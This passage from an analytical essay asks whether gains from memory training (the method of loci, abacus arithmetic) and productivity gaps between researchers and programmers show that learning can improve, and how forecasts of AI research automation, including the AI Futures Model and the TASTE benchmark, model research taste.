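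These codes helped him remember the digits in each group but not the order of the groups. To remember the order, he decided in advance how to divide the string. He put three or four digits in each group, combined several groups into a larger group, and eventually combined several of those into an even larger one. His response times reflected these divisions. When Chase and Ericsson gave him one group and asked for the one before or after it, he took 4.4 seconds if both belonged to the same larger group and 10.1 seconds if they did not.

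The researchers also tested the codes directly. When Faloon was averaging 16 digits, they gave him strings that he could not turn into running times, and his performance fell by about 20 per cent. His performance rose by more than 25 per cent when the strings consisted entirely of running times.

His short-term memory does not seem to have grown. He still worked with only three or four digits at once, and his span for consonants did not increase. He had learned a strategy that drew heavily on what he already knew about running.

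Other people's results depended on the strategy they used. A second runner learned Faloon's system and reached 68 digits. A woman who turned digits into dates and times of day improved about as fast as the two runners at first, but got stuck at about 18 digits. She never developed a way to organise her groups and tried to hold all the codes in short-term memory. She gave up after about 100 hours. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the runners had better learning algorithms, since they kept improving after she levelled off.

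The strategy also works for people who are not runners. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two young adults with average memory spans who learned to repeat 80 to 90 digits after instruction based on Chase and Ericsson's theory.

### The method of loci

Most memory champions use a much older technique, the *method of loci*, which dates back to ancient Greece. Suppose that a woman wants to remember the words *candle, horse, lemon, piano* and *letter* in order:

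1. She chooses a route she knows well, such as the way through her home from the front door to the hall, the kitchen, the stairs and the bedroom.
2. She imagines standing at the front door and pictures a candle dripping wax down it.
3. She moves on in her mind and leaves one picture at each place. A horse blocks the hall, lemons overflow from the kitchen sink, two men struggle with a piano on the stairs, and an enormous letter lies in the bed.
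4. To recall the words, she walks the route again in her mind and names what she finds.

The route keeps the words in order, and the pictures make them easier to remember. Digits and playing cards are hard to picture, so champions first learn a fixed image for each one. *Brain organization of a memory champion* (Chauvin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the system of Nelson Dellis, who has won the US championship six times. Each card stands for a person, an action and an object, and he combines three cards into one scene, so a pack of 52 takes 18 scenes. For example, the ace of spades, the ace of hearts and the two of diamonds become Arnold Schwarzenegger screaming at a basketball.

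Dellis did not have an especially good memory when he was young. At 27 he could memorise 178 digits in five minutes, and by 30 he could memorise 339.

### What brain scans of champions show

*Routes to remembering* (Maguire, Valentine and colleagues, 2002) compared ten people with exceptional memories, eight of them leading competitors at the World Memory Championships, with ten ordinary people. The two groups had almost the same estimated verbal IQ, 111 and 112 on average, and similar reasoning scores. Brain scans showed no significant difference in grey matter volume, though a study this small could miss a modest one.

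Both groups then studied three kinds of images and later tried to recognise them.

| Recognised, out of 30 | Exceptional memorisers | Ordinary people |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit numbers | 25.9 | 18.5 |
| Faces | 27.6 | 25.7 |
| Snowflakes | 19.7 | 19.7 |

Nine of the ten memorisers used the method of loci for at least some of the tasks. The memorisers had a large advantage with numbers, which they had practised turning into images, and none with snowflakes, which are hard to put into words. If their memory had been better for everything, they should have recognised more snowflakes too.

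Dresler, Shirer and colleagues studied 23 of the world's most successful memory athletes in *Mnemonic training reshapes brain networks to support superior memory* (2017). Seventeen of them were tested on 72 words and recalled nearly 71 on average after 20 minutes, while untrained people recalled about 40, according to Stanford Medicine's *Memorization tool bulks up brain's internal connections* (2017). The athletes' brains did not appear larger, either overall or in any particular region, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Learning to remember*.

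Some of the same researchers did find a difference when they looked more closely at the hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation. *Hippocampal–caudate nucleus interactions support exceptional memory performance* (Müller, Konrad and colleagues, 2017) reports that the front part of the hippocampus was larger in 23 leading memory athletes than in other people of the same age, sex and IQ. Training may have enlarged it, or people with a large front part may be more likely to take up the sport. However, its size did not clearly predict an athlete's world ranking, whereas the size of the right rear part did, even though that part was no larger in athletes than in the others. The athletes were also unusually intelligent, so the researchers had to look for comparable people among gifted students and members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs.

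A training experiment avoids the selection bias in studies of memory champions. Dresler and colleagues divided 51 young men with no experience of memory techniques into three groups of 17. One group learned the method of loci for six weeks, one practised a working-memory task, and one had no training. Discover's *You Can Become a Memory Champion, Too* gives the groups' average gains on the 72-word test.

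| Training | Extra words recalled |
|---|---|
| Method of loci | 35 |
| Working-memory task | 11 |
| None | 7 |

The loci group trained for half an hour a day, according to an article republished by Pocket, which adds up to at most 21 hours over six weeks. Four months later they still recalled 22 more words than before training. Their gain after six weeks was larger than the 31-word gap between athletes and untrained people, though the athletes had almost reached the maximum score. The athletes would have been much further ahead on a harder test, since Müller's athletes can learn 300 random words in 15 minutes without a mistake.

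The training also changed how activity in different regions of the novices' brains rose and fell together. These patterns can predict intelligence better than brain volume does, so a difference that looks like better wiring may partly result from a learned strategy.

### Arithmetic on an imaginary abacus

The mental abacus is a learned strategy for arithmetic. Children first learn to calculate on a real abacus and then to move its beads in their imagination. On a common type of abacus, each column represents one digit and has one bead worth five and four beads worth one each. To add 2 to 7, the child pictures the five-bead and two one-beads, then moves two more one-beads. The child reads the answer from the imagined abacus and doesn't need to keep a series of sums in mind.

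In the review *Cognitive training using the abacus*, five of six studies of children found that abacus training improved arithmetic. *Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans* cites early research by James Stigler, which found that abacus skill depended mainly on practice rather than on family background, ability or previous mathematical knowledge.

These results weaken Yudkowsky's argument, which relies on how badly most people multiply in their heads. People trained in a suitable method can solve very complex problems with the same kind of brain, so most people do badly at least partly because they never learned such a method.

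The evidence that abacus training improves thinking in general is weaker. *Visuospatial working memory of abacus trained and untrained children* compared children who had four months of training with a control group. The trained children improved more at repeating digits forwards and backwards, probably because they could picture the digits as beads. Both groups improved on a test of reasoning with visual patterns, so the training was probably not the cause. Studies lasting three to five years have reported better working memory, especially for images and positions. That might be a broader benefit, but remembering positions is close to what the children had practised.

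### How far the gains transfer

The gains from memory training are narrow, but there is little sign that other abilities suffer, contrary to the specialisation objection. Maguire's memorisers did as well as ordinary people on reasoning and visual memory. The main drawback seems to be the time training takes. Faloon could have spent his 230 hours learning something else.

Even a small change of material can remove most of the benefit of training. In *Can short-term memory be trained?*, people who practised remembering digits on a screen raised their score on that task from 406 to 659, while people who practised with circles went from 405 to 474 on the same digit task. The digit group had no clear advantage with spoken digits or with letters. In *Mnemonic-trained brain tuning to a regular odd-even pattern subserves digit memory*, children who practised turning digits into images for 22 days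 improved their short-term memory, but the benefit on other tasks was limited.

Chase and Ericsson describe an experiment in which people learned go and gomoku, two games that use the same board and stones but have different aims. They then saw the same arrangement of stones twice, the second time rotated and with the colours swapped so that they would not recognise it. When they thought it came from a game of go, they remembered the patterns that matter in go almost twice as well as those that matter in gomoku, and the result was reversed when they thought it came from gomoku.

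Working-memory training is meant to help more generally, since a person who could hold more in mind should do better at many tasks. *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* found that training raised average digit span from 8.1 to 8.6 but did not improve reasoning by analogy. The control group's span also rose, from 7.7 to 8.1, so training may have added only about 0.15 digits.

Other experiments are more encouraging. *Dual n-back working memory training evinces superior transfer effects* used a task in which people follow two streams of items and report when an item matches one from a set number of steps earlier. Digit span improved after this training and after training in the method of loci, but not in an untrained group. *Working memory training improves episodic memory in older people* found that training improved memory for events and scores on a test of remembering while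 reading, but not digit span. Together, these experiments suggest at most modest benefits beyond the trained task.

The gains from memory training are narrow, so they also can't explain why people with high IQs tend to do better on many different tests, including tests of unfamiliar problems. But a technique for memorizing digits or word lists can produce a larger gap on a single test than IQ normally does.

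### Unused capacity

The best reply in favour of room for improvement is that people don't use all their capacity until someone shows them how. In *Simple Spans Underestimate Verbal Working Memory Capacity* (2020), Barrouillet, Gorin and Camos tested this with very little training. They believe that people can hold about four letters in mind by repeating them and about four more by keeping attention on them. That should allow a span of eight letters, but most people manage only about six. Barrouillet and colleagues suspected that people try to repeat too many letters and so use both methods poorly.

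Twenty students simply had to remember lists of letters. Another 20 had to repeat the first three, four or five letters aloud until the end of the list, and remember the rest without repeating them. After three practice lists, the second group reached an average best span of 7.3 letters, against 6.1 for the first. The second group recalled both the repeated letters and the later ones better. Repeating only three letters gave no clear advantage, as one would expect if three letters did not fill the store for repeated letters.

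An increase of 20 per cent is far smaller than Faloon's, but hours of practice cannot explain it. The students in the first group had spent their lives remembering names, numbers and instructions, yet had not adopted a method that takes a few minutes to teach.

The instruction improved a strategy, so the result is not direct evidence of a fault in the learning algorithm. Much of the possible gain also comes from teaching. The second runner learned Faloon's system from the researchers, and the novices in Dresler's experiment learned a method that people have passed on for more than two thousand years. Davidson and Houlden already count better teaching material separately, as higher-quality data, so also counting these gains as differences in learning algorithms would count them twice.

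But finding strategies is part of learning. Faloon thought of using running times after four days, while the woman who used dates never found a way past 18 digits. A brain that reliably found good strategies on its own would learn more from the same experience, which is what a better learning algorithm means. This is the most plausible way memory training could show that learning algorithms have room for improvement.

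Failing to find a good method for memorizing random digits may not be a flaw in how people learn, because few people need to remember 79 digits and the skill takes hundreds of hours to acquire. The failure is stronger evidence of a flaw when people need to learn the material. *Delaying memory decline* cites a study in which students in an endocrinology class recalled more with the method of loci than with self-directed learning. Those students had good reason to remember the material, but years of studying had evidently not led them to this better method.

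## Differences between researchers, and their use in forecasts of AI progress

People's results can differ even more in scientific research than in memory training, because a scientist needs several skills at once and the effects of those skills multiply. Forecasters use the gap between ordinary and outstanding researchers to estimate how much an AI system with better judgement than any human would speed up AI research. Their forecasts therefore depend on how much of the gap in researchers' output is due to differences in ability.

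### Shockley's eight hurdles

The physicist William Shockley counted the papers and patents that researchers in laboratories and university departments produced. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he reports that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ far less in how fast they can talk or run a mile.

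An ecologist's essay, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, describes one of his explanations. To publish a paper, a researcher has to clear eight hurdles:

1. think of a good problem
2. work on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write up
5. write adequately
6. learn from criticism
7. submit the paper to a journal
8. persist with any changes the journal wants

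If p₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the second and so on, then

rate of publishing ∝ p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

Suppose that an average researcher has an even chance at each hurdle. One project in 256 then becomes a paper. Someone who is 50 per cent better at every hurdle has a 75 per cent chance at each, and publishes one project in ten. That is

1.5^8 ≈ 25.6

times as many papers. Working backwards, a fiftyfold gap in output requires one person to be only 1.63 times as good as another at each step.

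Few people are much better than others at all eight skills, but a researcher can be exceptionally productive without that. If the skills are independent and being 50 per cent better at each one is one SD, then each SD of the combined result multiplies output by about 3.1. An output 25.6 times the typical one is then 2.8 SDs above typical. About one person in 430 would reach that level, usually with some outstanding skills and some ordinary ones. Multiplying the skills also gives output a *lognormal* distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. In such a distribution, most people publish little and a few publish a great deal, as Shockley found.

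Several of the hurdles have little to do with learning. For example, resubmitting a paper after a rejection mostly takes persistence. Other processes can produce the same curve, so counting papers cannot show which explanation is right. Readers of the essay pointed out that early success brings money, students and better jobs, which then bring more success. Some researchers also have better colleagues, or run large groups whose members do much of the work. Shockley also suggested that thinking power itself might follow a lognormal curve because ideas combine with one another.

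### The tenfold programmer

Programming is easier to study, because researchers can give everyone the same task and time them. Sackman, Erikson and Grant did this in 1968 with professional programmers who averaged seven years' experience. The slowest took about 20 times as long as the fastest to write the code and more than 25 times as long to find the errors in it, according to Construx's *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*. Ratios like these led to the popular idea of the "10x programmer".

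But the programmers had not all worked under the same conditions. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, Dickey later corrected for this and attributed only a ratio of 5 to 1 to the programmers themselves. The article also cites Laurent Bossavit, who argues that the studies behind the tenfold claim are poor, that nobody has replicated them, and that there is no agreed measure of programmers' productivity. Counting lines of code can mislead, because a programmer who writes fewer may have found the better solution.

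The size of the gap also depends on whom one compares, as Prechelt (2019) points out about his own data in *The Mythical 10x Programmer*. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) takes a ratio of 3.7 between the 90th percentile and the median from those data, and concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones.

The most careful comparison is by Jørgensen, in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*. He used four datasets in which developers solved 21 programming tasks, and measured productivity as one divided by the time each person took. Developers had to keep working until their solution was good enough, so nobody could score higher by quickly submitting a bad one. The more productive half were 2.44 times as productive as the other half.

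About 30 per cent of the variation came from individual developers doing better on some occasions than on others. If productivity follows a lognormal distribution, removing this variation lowers the ratio between the halves to about 2, and each standard deviation then multiplies productivity by about 1.5.

| Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Slowest and fastest coding times, 1968 | 20 |
| The same study, corrected by Dickey | 5 |
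| The same study, within groups of four or five who shared a task and working conditions, Jørgensen | 4 |
| Middle of the slowest quarter and middle of the fastest, 61 experiments that Jørgensen cites | 5 |
| 90th percentile and median, Prechelt's data | 3.7 |
| More and less productive halves, Jørgensen | 2.4 |
| The same, without variation within one person | about 2 |

In *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), William Nichols of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute reports a different kind of imbalance, with a few very low performances accounting for most of the differences. This is closer to Grace's analogy of a yard of broken rocket cars than to a few people having an unusually good design. But Jørgensen's curves have their long tail at the top, so Nichols's description doesn't always fit programmers.

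Larger gaps appear in ordinary work. Jørgensen cites a company where almost 200 programmers worked on the same application over 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77 per cent of the tasks, about ten times as many per person as the rest. But some of the others worked on the application only part of the time, and the programmers didn't all have the same tasks.

Jørgensen also found that the gap between developers stayed about the same as they gained experience. If the more productive developers were also learning faster on the job, the gap should have widened. Gaps in programming speed are therefore rather weak evidence of gaps in learning rate.

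### Why star AI researchers earn so much

In Shockley's day, pay was a poor guide to researchers' ability, though it might seem a better one than a count of papers because employers have their own money at stake. The best researchers earned perhaps 50 to 100 per cent more than average ones but produced at least ten times as much, so Shockley argued that laboratories should pay whatever it took to hire them.

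AI companies pay their most sought-after researchers more than $30 million a year, according to *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. That is more than ten times what most of their colleagues earn, and hundreds of times the roughly $50,000 that a postdoctoral researcher earns at a university. But Epoch AI argues that pay would differ enormously even if the best-paid researchers were only slightly better than the others.

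The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the *superstar effect*. It arises when one person's work can reach a very large market and several less talented people cannot replace one more talented person. Usain Bolt won the Olympic 100 metres in 2012 by 0.12 seconds, and most people don't know who came second. An American actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the same ratio for truck drivers is only 1.4.

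AI research meets both conditions. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year from one model. If hiring one candidate instead of another raises that revenue by 0.1 per cent, the better candidate is worth an extra $50 million a year.

An AI company can't match a star researcher by hiring more people, because its chips limit how many experiments it can run. In Epoch AI's example, a company has room for ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher learns something useful from two of them, and a star from three. Five more very good researchers would probably pick the same two useful experiments, so the company pays a great deal for a star who is only 1.5 times as good.

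Some reasons for high pay have nothing to do with research ability. Star researchers know the results of expensive experiments that their next employer has not run, and many manage teams. Companies that believe they are racing for an enormous prize may pay almost anything to improve their chances slightly, and they may misjudge how much one person matters.

Epoch AI concludes that if a hundredfold gap in pay reflected a hundredfold gap in quality, AI systems that matched the best researchers would speed up progress far more than systems that matched average ones. If most of the pay gap comes from the superstar effect, the difference in speedup could be much smaller. But Epoch AI doubts that people who expect a rapid takeoff rely much on evidence from pay.

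### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does not use pay. The model forecasts when AI will take over coding and then the rest of AI research, and how fast AI will improve after that. It separates coding from *research taste*, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Better code lets a company run experiments sooner, while better taste lets it get more from each one:

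research effort = research taste × rate of experiments

The median researcher has a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs higher, has a taste of 3.7. The model assumes that each SD multiplies taste by the same amount, so at z SDs above the median

taste = 3.7^(z / 3.1)

| SDs above the median researcher | Research taste |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 6.2 | 14 |
| 9.3 | 51 |

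The last row is close to the model's "superintelligent AI researcher" milestone. The AI Futures Project defines this as a system whose lead over the best human researcher at the company is twice that person's lead over the median researcher. If the best human is 3.1 SDs above the median and leads are measured in SDs, this system is 9.3 SDs above the median and gets about 50 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher.

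The factor of 1.5 per SD is about the same as Jørgensen's data imply for programmers. The agreement may be a coincidence, since he measured speed on set tasks and the model is about judgement, but it suggests that 3.7 is not implausibly high.

The forecast is sensitive to it. As AI systems improve their own software, further improvements become harder to find, but the systems' taste also gets better. Let m be the number of times that taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and β a measure of how quickly new improvements get harder to find. If taste is the only thing that improves, each doubling of research speed takes

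2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates by itself if m is greater than β. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity", and it happens in 38 per cent of the simulations. In the median case each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last, so β is about 1.26 times m.

Because m is proportional to the logarithm of the gap between the top and median researcher, raising that gap from 3.7 to 3.7^1.26, or about 5.2, would bring the median case to the tipping point. Nobody has measured research taste precisely enough to distinguish 3.7 from 5.2. An earlier survey of researchers at AI companies led to an estimate that a laboratory staffed only by top researchers would be 6.25 times as productive as one staffed only by median researchers, but only 2.5 times as productive as a real laboratory, which already has some top researchers. These estimates cover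 all skills, not just taste, but they show how far reasonable guesses can differ.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) avoids the problem by treating taste and software engineering as one skill. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, warns that progress could be faster than its model predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

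### Twelve answers and a ceiling

The evidence that each SD multiplies taste by the same factor comes from a survey of 12 people. If the assumption is right, taste should rise as steeply per SD from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top, so the ratio of the first slope to the second should be 1. The median ratio was 1.01 if the respondents were thinking of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if they were thinking of 100.

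That is close to 1, but it is an average of 12 people's impressions of other researchers. These 12 people may have judged taste by results, which also depend on the other factors on Shockley's list.

In a public discussion of the model, one reader doubted that somebody nine SDs above the median could find research ideas 50 times as good. One of the model's developers replied that it includes a ceiling on taste, so taste grows more slowly than the formula implies as it approaches that ceiling. He considered the formula a good approximation around the human range, citing the survey, which he advised taking with "a huge grain of salt".

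This is a fair defence of the formula for existing researchers. But the objection was about a hypothetical researcher, for whom the answer depends on where the ceiling is, and the survey cannot show that. The AI Futures Project says the limits slow progress somewhat but usually have little effect on the time to superintelligence. It also acknowledges that many of the model's inputs are "intuitive guesses".

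Another complaint was that the model averages the taste of everyone at a company. A few top people choose research directions for all the others, so their taste probably matters more than it would in an average. The developers had meant to change this but ran out of time.

A third reader questioned whether taste is a fixed quantity. On this view, it consists of rules of thumb that researchers learn from experiments, textbooks and colleagues, and it goes out of date as the field changes. Much of the 3.7 may then come from what an outstanding researcher already knows. An AI system could get some of that knowledge from books and interviews, but it would need new experiments to keep its taste current, and the number would depend on its learning algorithm.

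### Two ways to extend the human scale

Formulas that agree about people can disagree enormously about what lies beyond them. Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research compares two.

In one formula, each OOM improves an AI system's rank in a profession by a factor of 20, for example from 1,000th best to 50th. Once the system ranks first, Greenblatt extends the scale by imagining more Earths, so a further tenfold improvement in rank makes it as good as the best person from ten Earths. The other formula uses his rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM and assumes that ability in the profession follows a normal curve.

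Greenblatt applies both to a gain of six orders of magnitude, his median guess for the first year after AI takes over AI research. He starts with a system that ranks about 100th in a typical research field of two million people.

| | Rank formula | SD formula |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from six OOMs | about 10^8 in rank | 7.2 SDs |
| Final position | best of about a million Earths | about 11 SDs above the median |
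| In SDs above the median | about 7 | about 11 |
| In Earths | about a million | about 10^21 |

The formulas diverge because the normal curve falls so quickly that each further SD is a much bigger step in rank than the one before. In a field of two million, the best person on one Earth should be about 5 SDs above the median. It would take about 500 Earths to find somebody at 6 SDs and 400,000 to find somebody at 7. If the AI Futures formula for taste applied to Greenblatt's SDs, the final system would have a taste of about 20 by the rank formula and about 100 by the SD formula.

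Greenblatt thinks the rank formula may be more accurate near the top of the human range, which AI systems have historically taken a while to cross. Beyond that range, he prefers SDs, citing the board game Go. He thinks the best Go program that developers could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and that perhaps no number of Earths would produce a person who could beat it.

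He doesn't believe that people could ever be 11 SDs above the median. Human variation probably ends at 7 to 9 SDs without aggressive genetic engineering, so beyond that point he uses SDs only to measure machines, on a scale extrapolated from human data. He also warns that the benefits of extra ability might fall sharply just above the level of the best humans, even if no such drop is visible among people.

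Another forecaster sees a reason to expect the opposite. The most able researcher in the world can find ideas that were nearly impossible for anyone to find before, and nobody else has already found the easiest of them. Comparing the best person in a field with the tenth best might show whether returns rise in this way, but the survey compared top researchers with median ones.

### What ability is worth and whether anyone can have it

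All these forecasts use differences between people to estimate the value of greater ability. The argument from human differences uses them to show that greater ability is attainable, which requires different evidence. For example, the prize money at a marathon shows what each minute off a runner's time is worth, but not whether anybody could finish in an hour and a half.

When estimating the value of ability, it hardly matters why one researcher has better taste than another. Even if a top researcher's taste came entirely from 20 years of practice, a machine with the same taste would still get 3.7 times as much from each experiment. The risk is mistaking something else for taste, such as persistence, good colleagues or a high salary.

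Whether differences between people show that better learning is attainable depends only on what causes them. Even when the cause supports that conclusion, the differences are evidence only that learning can be as good as the best person's.

The forecasts therefore need another basis for judging what is attainable. The AI Futures Project estimates how fast AI taste will improve from the speed at which AI systems have crossed the human range on other measures, then adds its ceiling on taste. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden also estimate the returns to research effort separately from the distance to the limits of software. Greenblatt simply assumes that the gains continue for six orders of magnitude.

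### Testing the taste of AI systems

Tests of AI systems could replace some of these assumptions with measurements. In one informal experiment, researchers collected 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. They ranked the papers by how fast other scientists began to cite them. They gave AI models the core ideas of two papers at a time and asked which was better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the ranking. But citations depend on fashion and fame as well as quality, and nobody tested how well human researchers would do.

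*TASTE*, a 2026 Anthropic benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, does compare models with people. They had an AI model write 135 AI safety research proposals, and asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. A model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

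| | Agreement with the preferred choice |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Most of the 19 AI models | no better than chance |
| Claude Fable 5, least reasoning | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5, most reasoning | 60% |
| Other researchers, estimated | 77% |

With 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40 and 60 per cent 19 times out of 20, so even the best result is only just distinguishable from luck. Some of the failures have simple causes. The models' choices changed when the proposals appeared in a different order, and the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, the models scored 17 percentage points higher on the affected pairs, though there were only 18 such pairs.

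A reader in the AI Futures discussion rates AI taste more highly. He cites three other studies of AI-generated ideas and predictions of research results, and thinks models from about 2024 already had roughly the taste of a doctoral student at a top university. The studies tested different tasks, so both judgements could be right.

Before discussion, and with every level of confidence included, the researchers agreed with one another about which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Among confident judgements made after discussion, agreement was 68 per cent. One AI model wrote all the proposals, so many of them may have been about equally good. But if experienced researchers often disagree about which of two ideas is better, it will be hard to check whether the best researcher really has 3.7 times the taste of the median one.

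The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers rather than the success of the proposals, because nobody carried them out. A system with better taste than the researchers would sometimes disagree with them for good reasons, and TASTE would score those disagreements as mistakes.
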